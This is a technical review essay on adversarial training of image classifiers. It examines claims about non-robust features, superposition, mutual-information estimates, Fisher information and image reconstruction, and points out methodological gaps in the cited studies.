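The test disadvantages non-robust features more than it may seem. An image rebuilt from a normal network still looks like its random starting image, so a method that learns without labels will represent that visible content, which is unrelated to the label. In any case, clean accuracy measures ordinary classification, so adversarial training can still lower it by removing a shortcut that helps only with that task.

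### Where discarded signals help and where they mislead

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on the relabelled images reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Random labels allow leakage, so robust features may have contributed to this accuracy.

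They also compared TRADES with normal training on clean test images and on images with damage such as noise and blur. All accuracies here give every class equal weight.

| Images | Normal, clean | TRADES, clean | Normal, damaged | TRADES, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

TRADES also did better on damaged images in two of the other three datasets. The signals it discards seem to help mainly when test images closely resemble the training images. Mouton and colleagues attribute the whole drop in clean accuracy to lost features, but some of the drop could come from overfitting or too little data.

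Fragile signals may also cause errors on clean images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet images. Only the normal network was right on 10.0% of the images and only the robust one on 4.3%, so the robust network's accuracy was 5.7 points lower. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the normal network correctly classified up to 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had got right.

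That recovery is partly due to selection. The normal network got all of these images wrong, so any change could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from this group, but others replaced them and the group's size hardly changed. Many of the group's images may be borderline cases on which any two networks would disagree.

### Superposition

A 2025 proposal attributes fragility to how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can store only 20 features in perpendicular directions. If each feature is rarely active, the layer can store many more in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. An active feature then slightly activates the others, and the network learns thresholds that suppress this interference.

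Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the network ignores activations below 0.5. An ordinary image that fully activates two of the others adds 0.2 to the feature's activation, and the threshold removes it. An attacker who can raise every feature by 0.2 adds only 0.2 by raising this feature directly, but raising the other 50 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real occurrence of the feature.

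*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per unit, and in the networks they compared, features overlapped about half as much as they did with normal training.

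For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. These approximations were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. But a layer whose output varied in fewer ways would also be easier to approximate, even if its features had never overlapped. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody can yet directly change superposition in a real network, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability it causes.

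The proposal suggests a different explanation for the relabelling experiment. The perturbation might activate useful features through their overlaps, without adding any fragile pattern that is itself useful. A new network could learn from this only if its features overlapped in similar ways. This is possible if the overlaps depend on which features tend to occur together in the data.

Superposition also gives a different explanation for the loss of accuracy. If robustness requires less overlap between features, a network of a given size can store fewer of them, and it leaves out some that would be robust in a larger network. The loss should then shrink as networks get wider, as Mądry and colleagues found. The same prediction follows from Nakkiran's earlier argument about classifiers that are too simple, so this result is not evidence for superposition over limited capacity in general. If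 the useful signals are fragile in the images themselves, some of the loss should remain however wide the network is.

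## Do adversarially trained networks extract less information from the input?

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) estimated how much a network's layers reveal about their inputs and found lower values after adversarial training than after normal training. Lower values would be expected if adversarial training discards useful signals, but they are weak evidence that the network extracts less information. The estimates depend mainly on how far apart a layer's outputs lie, and adversarial training can bring the outputs closer together without removing anything that a later layer could read.

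### Mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain the value of a variable is. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Information is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If all ten digits are equally likely, the label of a handwritten digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

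Mutual information is how much the entropy of one variable falls when another becomes known. Let X be the image, Y its label and T the output of a layer, taken as one long list of numbers. The information that the layer carries about the label is

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

If T revealed only whether a digit is odd or even, five digits would remain possible. The entropy would fall from 3.32 to 2.32 bits, so I(T; Y) would be 1 bit.

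I(T; X), the information about the image, has the same form. Because mutual information is symmetric, I(T; X) also equals H(T) − H(T | X), which is what researchers estimate. It is never smaller than I(T; Y), because the layer receives information about the label only through the image.

A network's output can have high mutual information with the label even when its predictions are wrong. A network that called every cat a dog and every dog a cat would give as much information about the label as one that classified them all correctly.

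### Why the exact value is no help

Suppose a layer outputs only the brightness of one pixel, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The first binary digit of the output shows which half of the range the brightness is in, which is 1 bit of information. Each further digit adds another bit, and an exact number has infinitely many digits. I(T; X) is therefore infinite, even though the layer has dropped all the other pixels.

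Zhang and colleagues give a general proof for any layer whose output is a continuous, deterministic function of the image:

1. Write I(T; X) as H(T) − H(T | X).
2. A given image always produces the same output. Treat that output as spread evenly over a tiny interval of width Δ, which has entropy log Δ. (The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative.)
3. As Δ shrinks to zero, log Δ falls to minus infinity, and so does H(T | X).
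4. Subtracting minus infinity from H(T) gives plus infinity, provided H(T) is finite.

I(T; X) is finite when computed over a finite set of images, but it can still be the same for trained and untrained networks. If 10,000 test images are equally likely, their entropy is 13.3 bits, or 9.21 nats. I(T; X) equals that entropy for any network that produces a different output for each image, trained or not.

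In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) rounded the output of every unit in a small MNIST convolutional network to one of two values. The rounded outputs of every layer still differed between nearly all 10,000 images throughout training.

### Adding noise or bins

To get a number that varies, researchers blur the outputs before measuring them. The kernel-density method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each output. H(T | X) is then the entropy of the noise, which is finite, and I(T; X) measures how well the outputs can be told apart through the noise. For N images with outputs t₁ to t_N, the estimate is

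Î(T; X) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log { (1/N) Σₖ exp( −‖tⱼ − tₖ‖² / (2γσ²) ) }

The exponential measures how similar two outputs are. It is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are many noise widths apart. For each output, the formula averages the similarity to all N outputs, including itself, and takes minus the logarithm. It then averages the results over all outputs. Setting γ to 1 gives an upper bound on the information that would survive the noise, and setting it to 4 gives a lower bound. The estimate ranges from zero, when all the outputs coincide, to log N, when they are all far apart. For 5,000 images, log N is 8.5 nats.

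The binning method divides each unit's range into intervals of width λ and replaces every output with the interval it falls in. It then counts how often each combination of intervals occurs and computes the entropy of those frequencies. This entropy estimates I(T; X) because the image determines the combination.

Both methods estimate I(T; Y) by computing the same quantity within each class, averaging it over the classes, and subtracting that average from the value for all images together.

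The estimates depend heavily on the width of the noise or the bins. An early convolutional layer can produce more than 10,000 numbers per image, so unless the bins are very wide, nearly every image has a unique combination of bins. The binned estimate of I(T; X) then stays at log N. The estimate of I(T; Y) also stays at its maximum, even for a network with random weights, because no two images of different classes share a combination.

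### Estimates during training

Zhang and colleagues trained networks normally and adversarially for 200 epochs on three datasets. One was STL-10, which has 96-by-96 colour photographs in ten classes but only 5,000 training images. All attacks used seven PGD steps.

| Dataset | Network | Budget | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 45/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small WideResNet | 8/255 | 2/255 |
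| STL-10 | Small WideResNet | 4/255 | 2/255 |

At each epoch, they fed 5,000 examples through the network and estimated I(T; X) and I(T; Y) at five layers, from near the input to the final class scores. They did this for both clean and attacked images, using the upper kernel bound, the lower kernel bound and binning.

The curves varied a lot between datasets and layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, both kinds of information grew in all five layers under normal training, but some layers followed different paths under adversarial training. Clean and attacked images gave nearly the same trends when the other settings were the same. For both kinds of image, the estimates rose later and ended lower under adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is harder and that the resulting networks extract less information from the input.

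The delay is unsurprising because adversarial training starts slowly, as Liu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, so almost any quantity that grows as a network learns would grow later. The lower final level needs more explanation. The WideResNets had only 16 to 64 filters per layer, compared with 160 to 640 in a WRN-34-10. Narrow networks hurt adversarial training more than normal training, so the gap might be smaller in the networks people now use.

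### Distance between outputs

In the discussion of their own results, Zhang and colleagues point out that both estimators describe the geometry of a layer's outputs. They illustrate this with five points in a plane that a grid divides into square bins. If three points share one bin and two share another, the estimate is

−(3/5 · log₂ 3/5 + 2/5 · log₂ 2/5) = 0.97 bits

If each point falls in its own bin, the estimate is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In both cases, five different images produced five different outputs, so a later layer that received the exact outputs could tell all five images apart.

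The estimate of I(T; Y) depends on which points share a bin. Suppose three of the points belong to one class and two to the other. If each class has its own bin, the estimate is 0.97 bits, which is all the information in the label. If both bins contain points from both classes, the estimate drops to 0.02 bits.

The kernel estimator reacts to distance more smoothly. The table applies it to two equally likely images, with noise of standard deviation 1.

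| Distance between the two outputs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 1 | 0.06 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 3 | 0.41 nats | 0.68 nats |
| 10 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |

Tripling the distance from 1 to 3 raises the upper bound from 0.22 to 0.68 nats, but the outputs carry no more information about the image. Without noise, any distance above zero identifies the image perfectly and gives the full log 2, or 0.69 nats. The increase would be meaningful if the outputs were actually noisy, because someone guessing which image produced an output would be right 69% of the time at a distance of 1 and 93% at a distance of 3. But Zhang and colleagues added the noise only to compute the estimate.

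*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) shows that this makes the estimate depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing all of a ReLU layer's outputs by three and multiplying the next layer's weights by three does not change the network's answer for any image. But two outputs that were 3 apart are now 1 apart, so the estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.22 nats.

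A more accurate estimator, which Zhang and colleagues propose for future work, would not remove the problem. If a unit multiplies a standard normal input by w, the exact mutual information after adding the noise is

½ log(1 + w²/σ²)

(The version that Saxe and colleagues printed omits the factor of 1/2.) With σ = 1, the information is 1.15 nats for w = 3 and 0.35 nats for w = 1, although the next layer can undo the difference by rescaling.

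The estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, which says that if a second layer computes its output only from the first layer's output, it cannot contain more information about the image than the first layer did. Zhang and colleagues found that their estimates did not always clearly follow this order. Saxe and colleagues explain that this happens because the analysis adds new noise to each layer separately and never passes it on to the next. If the second layer triples the first layer's output, the two outputs in the table move from 1 apart to 3 apart and the estimated information also triples, so the estimate isn't the amount of information that the network has extracted.

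### The information bottleneck debate

Researchers had already argued over such estimates for normally trained networks. Naftali Tishby and colleagues developed the information bottleneck theory, according to which a good representation keeps the information needed to predict the label and drops the rest of the image. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a small network first gained information about both the input and the label, then lost information about the input for most of its training. They argued that this second phase, compression, is why networks do well on new data.

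Under this theory, a low I(T; X) is a sign of successful learning, whereas Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a shortfall. I(T; Y), the information about the label, can distinguish the two interpretations. A network that had dropped only irrelevant detail would keep I(T; Y) high, but the estimates of both quantities ended lower in the adversarially trained networks.

Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment, in which a small network classifies 4,096 input patterns. Its units used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and the compression appeared as reported. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information rose throughout training in all the ReLU layers. The results differ because a single tanh unit pushes nearly every input to −1 or 1 as its weight grows, so nearly all outputs fall into the two end bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU unit has no upper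 limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more bins.

Compression also depended on the bins. When Saxe and colleagues made them narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, the estimate in most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training.

Goldfeld and colleagues built noise into the network by adding it to every hidden unit during both training and use. This makes mutual information finite and meaningful, and the data processing inequality holds because each layer passes its noisy output to the next. Some of these networks still compressed the input, and compression increased as images of the same class clustered more tightly. In one example, a single tanh unit receives the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. Four distinguishable outputs would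 carry 2 bits. As training pushes the first three outputs together, the information falls towards 0.81 bits, the amount needed to specify the label.

Goldfeld and colleagues also found that binned estimates for ordinary, noiseless networks follow the same clustering. So the earlier experiments had detected a real change, but in geometry rather than information. Clustering also didn't seem necessary for accuracy. When they constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression almost vanished, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

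Researchers later looked for less arbitrary measurements. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fitted the estimator to the range of each layer's activity, and *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computed exact values for networks whose units can take only a limited number of values. In *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) showed that mutual information is finite in networks that use a form of dropout in which outputs are multiplied by continuous random noise.

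The geometric estimates might still serve as a substitute for mutual information if it always changed together with clustering. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, tested this on about 500 trained networks with noise built in. They measured how loose the clusters were by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class centres, a ratio that does not change when all the outputs are rescaled.

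In networks that learned how much noise to add, tighter clusters were associated with more mutual information, the opposite of what Goldfeld and colleagues had seen. The rank correlation between cluster looseness and mutual information was −0.83 on test data. In networks with dropout noise, it was −0.46 on training data, but it varied with the training settings and was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three groups of these networks.

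A toy model in the same paper suggests why there is no fixed relationship. Mutual information can be low because the clusters are tight or because the noise is strong compared with the outputs. Zhang and colleagues' kernel estimates cannot distinguish these cases. The estimates use the same noise for both kinds of network, so if adversarial training makes the outputs smaller, the noise becomes relatively stronger.

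### Smaller outputs

Adversarial training shrinks the class scores that the final layer outputs. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared these scores in normally and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The highest score was much lower on average after adversarial training. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores was also smaller, often close to zero and rarely above five.

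A network that still misclassifies many attacked training images has a lower cross-entropy loss if its scores are small. This is because large scores make the network confident, and cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The timing is also consistent with this explanation. In Seguin and colleagues' experiments, normal training quickly raised the highest score for nearly every training image, whereas with adversarial training most of these scores stayed low and rose only very late. A kernel estimate of the information at the final layer would therefore rise later and end lower for the adversarially trained network, even if both networks' scores identified the images equally well.

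We have less evidence about scale in earlier layers. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that binned information can be interpreted as a weight decay penalty, which suggests that the estimates vary with the size of the weights throughout a network. But nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found in these layers comes from scale.

An earlier result that seems to support them has the same weakness. In *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*, Sperl and Böttinger (2020) trained a LeNet-5 adversarially on MNIST and computed a score inspired by entropy, the average of −h log h over the outputs h of all units. The score fell within the first five epochs, as the network became more robust. But h is the size of an output, not a probability, so the score isn't an entropy. An output of 0.1 contributes 0.23, an output of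 0.37 contributes 0.37, and an output of 2 contributes −1.39. The score therefore falls when small outputs shrink or larger ones grow, and either can happen without a loss of information.

### Real losses

Some changes inside robust networks do remove information, such as the thresholding filters in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Each filter outputs zero for every pixel value on one side of its threshold, so later layers cannot recover the differences between those values from that filter. This discards shades of grey but keeps the pattern of black and white, which is nearly all a reader needs to recognise a digit.

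*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found something similar in the layer before the class scores. After normal training, every unit there responded to at least some test images, but after adversarial training, many were effectively inactive. However, label smoothing and logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores, also switched off roughly 400 units without involving any attack. So inactive units may be a side effect of keeping the scores small. Having fewer active units also reduces the distances between outputs, which lowers the kernel estimate, but the remaining units may carry the same information if the inactive ones were redundant.

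Information can also be defined by the effect of small changes to the input or the weights. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) also concludes that adversarial training reduces information, but in this sense rather than the one estimated here.

### Lower accuracy

Normally and adversarially trained networks also differ in how well they learn the task, and perfect estimates of information would not remove this difference. Seguin and colleagues' ResNet-18s reached 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after normal training and 74.0% after adversarial training. If each network's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its predicted class carries 2.84 bits about the label after normal training and 1.67 bits after adversarial training.

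An adversarially trained network's lower I(T; Y) at the final layer may largely reflect its lower accuracy, which can be measured without a mutual information estimator. Lower accuracy also affects I(T; X), since I(T; X) can't be smaller than I(T; Y). A network's scores are well spread when it separates the ten classes widely and overlap when it confuses classes such as cats and dogs.

The same association appears in the networks of Adilova, Petzka and colleagues that learned their own noise, where more accurate networks had more mutual information with the input (rank correlation 0.74 on test data). I would treat this figure with some caution, because the researchers varied a setting that deliberately trades information for accuracy.

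### Designing a better test

A better experiment would first remove the effect of scale. It could set the noise to a fixed fraction of the typical distance between outputs in the same layer of the same network, instead of using one noise level everywhere. Two outputs that are 1 apart with noise of 1 would then give the same estimate as two that are 3 apart with noise of 3. The choice of fraction is still arbitrary, so a convincing result would have to hold over a wide range of fractions.

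*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) used a scale correction of this kind to study how far attacks move a network's representations. It compared 45 small MNIST networks trained with one-step attacks to three trained normally, all fully connected rather than convolutional. The average movement was divided by the median distance between the representations of clean images in the same network. Under the strongest fast gradient sign attack, the corrected movement was 0.414 in the normal networks and 0.206 in those trained against that attack. In every comparison, representations moved no more in the adversarially trained networks than in the normal ones. Smaller outputs therefore don't fully explain the lower sensitivity of adversarially trained networks, but this lower sensitivity doesn't show that they have less information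 about the image.

The second control is accuracy. Researchers could stop normal training early, when the network is only as accurate as the robust one, and compare the information estimates at that point. If the estimates matched, the difference in accuracy would be enough to explain the original gap. Researchers could also compare fully trained networks, since the best robust CIFAR-10 networks now have a clean accuracy close to that of normally trained networks with similar designs. A gap between those networks would be much stronger evidence that adversarial training itself reduces information.

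Building the noise into the network would make the estimates meaningful, because shrinking the outputs would then reduce the information available to later layers. Moderate noise need not reduce accuracy. In the MNIST network of Goldfeld and colleagues, the number of errors stayed at about 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but rose to 2,200 with noise of 0.5. The main difficulty is the number of samples needed. For a network with at most ten units in each hidden layer, their theorem required four billion samples to guarantee an estimation error of about 10%. They used four million after checking that the estimates had stabilised.

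A different approach is to train a decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for small patches of the input to each convolutional layer and measured the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered on new images. The method needs no added noise, and the decoder can undo any rescaling. They also applied it to layers with random weights, which shows how much of the information loss comes from the architecture and how much from training.

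In seven of the nine normally trained ImageNet networks tested, the recovered share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Much of this drop came from mapping many inputs to fewer outputs, and training did not change the share in the same direction in every network. None of the networks was adversarially trained. Running the same test on normally trained, adversarially trained and random-weight versions of one architecture would address the question more directly than the existing estimates. The test might still miss the faint patterns that adversarial training is supposed to discard, because they account for very little of the variance in a patch.

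A measure of total information can hide a change in which information a network extracts. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which mattered for the answer. The network's information about all the inputs together showed no compression, but its information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose and then fell. A robust network could similarly lose information about fragile patterns while gaining it about others, with little effect on the total. Detecting that would require measuring different kinds of information separately. Zhang and colleagues attempted this in another experiment by distorting the texture or the shape of the images.

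## How can a network use less information when the image can be rebuilt from it?

A layer can hold details of an image that the network never uses to choose a class. It may therefore be possible to rebuild a recognisable picture from an adversarially trained network's internal output, even if the network's decision depends on less of the image than a normal network's does. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) made this argument mathematically in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. Their argument has several gaps, but experiments on reconstruction and on transfer to new tasks support the distinction between what a layer holds and what the classifier uses.

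### Rebuilding an image

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tried to recover images from the last layer before the class scores. If R(x) is that layer's output for image x, the procedure is:

1. Record R(x₂) for a target image x₂.
2. Start from an unrelated image x₁, or from random noise.
3. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent on the pixels to find a change δ that makes ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖ as small as possible.

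Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of search to build their robust training images. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50s trained normally and adversarially (with an l-2 budget) on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet.

With the normal network, the search nearly matched the target's representation, but the picture still looked like the starting image. With the robust network, the result resembled the target, whichever image the search started from. This also worked for photographs from classes absent from the training data and for structured random patterns. The robust network therefore kept more than the features that separate its own classes.

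Adversarial training changed the network's behaviour well beyond the small changes it was trained to resist, so that resistance alone does not explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from the starting image. Small moves were enough to come close to the target's representation in the normal network, but in the robust network the search could not come close until the limit was much larger than the training budget.

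The rebuilt image only approximates the original. A ResNet-50's representation has 2,048 numbers, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values, so many images must share each representation, and the search finds one of them. A recognisable result shows that the representation determines the picture's main content, but fine detail may be missing.

### Information held, read and used

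Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for how cat-like the image is and one for the brightness of the background. The classifier multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, so no change in brightness can alter the class. A new linear layer could still read the brightness from the representation, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

Information can also be present but hard to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. The paper defines usable information relative to a limited set of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies this idea to networks, where a representation that encodes the label in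 a very nonlinear way can have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) proposes a measure of the information a trained network uses, rather than what a separate decoder could extract. The paper points out that nothing forces a network to discard the details it does not need. Terzi and colleagues applied this measure to adversarial training.

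### Fisher information about the input

The argument begins with how strongly a representation responds to small changes in the image. Fisher information measures this, but only for random outputs. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, get around this by assuming Gaussian noise in the output, as the kernel estimates of mutual information do. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel value. With noise of standard deviation 1, the Fisher information at that image is

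S = JᵀJ

For a small change δ, the quantity δᵀSδ is the squared distance that the output moves.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, and its first output is twice the first input while its second output is half the second input. S then has an eigenvalue of 4 for the first input and 0.25 for the second. Changing the first input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.2, and changing the second by the same amount moves it by 0.05.

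Terzi and colleagues showed that when an attacker makes a small l-2 change of size ε, the largest possible KL divergence between the output's distributions before and after is about

(ε²/2) · λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S. They call S the sensitivity matrix. In the example, a budget of 0.1 gives 0.02. Random noise of the same size replaces λ₁ with the average eigenvalue, which gives about 0.011. The gap can be far larger for images, because thousands of insensitive directions pull the average down. This helps explain why training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on attacks.

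Adversarial training discourages large changes in the output, so Terzi and colleagues treat it as a penalty on the Fisher information. For a two-class linear model that gives the correct class a probability p, the matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue,

p(1 − p) · ‖w‖²

In the linear example from the beginning, w = (2, −1) and the margin is 1.5, so p is 0.82 and the eigenvalue is 0.75. With an l-2 budget of 0.25, the approximate divergence is 0.023 and the exact value is 0.029. At a fixed confidence, only shortening w lowers the eigenvalue.

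Terzi and colleagues therefore checked whether larger budgets also reduce the norm of the weights in deep networks. The norm fell only for budgets above 1, and they suggest that there may be two different regimes. The test is weak evidence either way, because a ResNet's batch normalisation layers rescale each filter's output, so the network can have a large weight norm and low sensitivity, or the reverse.

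### Noise on the weights

Fisher information describes the response to tiny changes around one image. To connect it with mutual information, Terzi and colleagues use the effective information of Achille and colleagues, which has three steps:

1. Measure how much the network's predictions change when each weight moves slightly. This is the Fisher information of the weights, F_w.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the weights with covariance β·F_w⁻¹, so that a weight gets more noise the less it matters. With β = 0.01, a weight with a Fisher information of 100 gets noise of standard deviation 0.01, and one with a Fisher information of 1 gets 0.1.
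3. Compute the mutual information between the image and the layer's output under the noisy weights.

The noise barely changes the predictions, so if it hides some detail of the image, the predictions did not depend on that detail. The choice of F_w⁻¹ comes from minimising the expected loss plus β times the "information in the weights", which is roughly the length of the code needed to store the weights precisely enough for the task.

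Unlike the kernel estimates, effective information does not change when a layer's outputs shrink and the next layer scales them back up. If one layer's weights shrink to a third and the next layer's triple, the predictions become three times as sensitive to each of the shrunken weights. The Fisher information of those weights is then nine times as large and their noise is a third as large, so the noise shrinks by the same factor as the signal.

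Achille and colleagues derived the approximation

I_eff ≈ H(x) − the average over x of { ½ log( (2πe)ᵏ / |F| ) }

where H(x) is the entropy of the images, k is the number of dimensions and |F| is the determinant of the noisy output's Fisher information about the image. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and halving it lowers the effective information by 0.35 nats. Terzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces effective information because it reduces F.

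### Gaps in the argument

Adversarial training penalises the largest eigenvalue, but effective information depends on the product of all of them. In the two-input example, the eigenvalues 4 and 0.25 have a product of 1. If training lowers the first to 2 and the second stays at 0.25, the product falls to 0.5 and the effective information falls by 0.35 nats. If the second also rises to 1, the product is 2 and the effective information rises by 0.35 nats, even though the worst-case response has weakened.

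The effect on the other eigenvalues has to be measured experimentally. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one version of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value, whose square is the largest eigenvalue of S. In their experiments, adversarial training dampened the singular values more generally. This makes a smaller product of eigenvalues plausible, though part of the dampening could come from smaller outputs, an effect the weight noise would cancel.

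A second gap is that the attack acts on the class probabilities, while the conclusion is about the representation. Terzi and colleagues prove that a linear layer cannot have more Fisher information about the image (measured by the sum of the eigenvalues) than the representation it takes as input. So limiting the sensitivity of the class scores does not limit the sensitivity of the representation. In the example with cat-likeness and brightness, the brightness feature could be arbitrarily sensitive to the image, since its weight is zero.

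The formula also fails when the representation has fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, as in a ResNet-50. Some changes to the image then have no effect on the representation, at least to first order. Their eigenvalues are zero, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. The derivation assumes that each representation nearly determines its image, which is untrue here unless we consider only the directions in which photographs vary.

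More direct evidence comes from Terzi and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found that the variance of the weight noise rose with the perturbation budget used in training. Larger budgets therefore lowered the Fisher information of the weights. This also lowers the Fisher information of the noisy output, unless the network becomes more sensitive to its input.

This finding and that of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, that the largest curvatures of the loss rose with the budget, can both hold. They looked at the 20 most curved directions of the loss under attack, while Terzi and colleagues' noise variance combines all directions and is defined using the loss on clean images. Adversarial training could greatly increase the curvature in a few directions and reduce it in most of the others.

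### Effective images

Terzi and colleagues also tried to show what a network uses. They ran the reconstruction search with weight noise, aiming for an "effective image" that keeps only the details that survive the noise. Their definition adds the noise when computing the target's representation, but their algorithm does a different calculation, leaving the target clean and adding fresh noise to the network at every step of the search. In their CIFAR-10 examples, the colour green was closely tied to the class "frog", so a feature can survive the noise without being a good way to recognise the object.

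Adding noise once, before the search began, improved the reconstructions and shortened the search from 8,000 steps to about 200. The noise cannot have added information about the target, so it must have helped the search, perhaps by moving it away from a bad starting region. Reconstruction quality therefore depends partly on how easy the search is.

With a ResNet-18, reconstructions were best at an intermediate training budget. Terzi and colleagues explain that at lower budgets the network is too irregular for the search to succeed, and at higher budgets details of the image start to disappear. This loss of detail at higher budgets is the most direct sign in their experiments that strong adversarial training removes details from the representation, though it rests on looking at a few pictures.

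The two papers disagree about what the noise represents. Terzi and colleagues say it approximates the randomness of training, which comes from using a different small batch of images for each update. Achille and colleagues stress that it is hypothetical and unrelated to that randomness. The second reading is safer, because a trained network classifies images with fixed, noise-free weights. On that reading, effective information measures how much the predictions depend on a detail, so a low value doesn't mean the detail is missing from the output.

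### Why reconstruction fails for normal networks

A failed reconstruction does not prove that a normal network has lost information about the image, because mutual information depends only on images that actually occur. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a pattern of random noise have the same representation. Anyone who knows that the input was a photograph can rule out the noise, so sharing a representation loses no information about photographs. The search in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment was not restricted to photographs, so it could stop at an image that no camera would produce.

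*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) supplied that knowledge by adding a preference for smooth images to the search. With this preference, it recovered recognisable pictures from every convolutional layer of a normally trained network, although they became blurrier in later layers. It also recovered the main visual features of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class.

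Robust networks keep an advantage even when the decoder learns what photographs look like. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) trained an image generator to invert the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the robust version preserved colours and edges well, while those from the normal version had clear colour distortions. Because any trained decoder is limited, this result shows that the robust features are easier to decode, but not whether they contain more information in total.

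In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured how recognisable such images are instead of judging by eye. They started from noise, adjusted it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph, and called the results model metamers. In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories.

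People could recognise metamers from the early layers of normal networks, but their accuracy on metamers from the last layers was close to chance. Adversarial training made the late-layer metamers much more recognisable in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, though never as recognisable as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness preference to the search made metamers from a normal AlexNet more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did.

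Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of normally trained ones. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes some of the blind spots peculiar to a single network. If it had only added new ones, other networks should have recognised the metamers less well.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets were about equally robust, but the one designed to avoid distortions when shrinking its feature maps had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. Robustness alone therefore doesn't explain why adversarial training makes images easier to rebuild.

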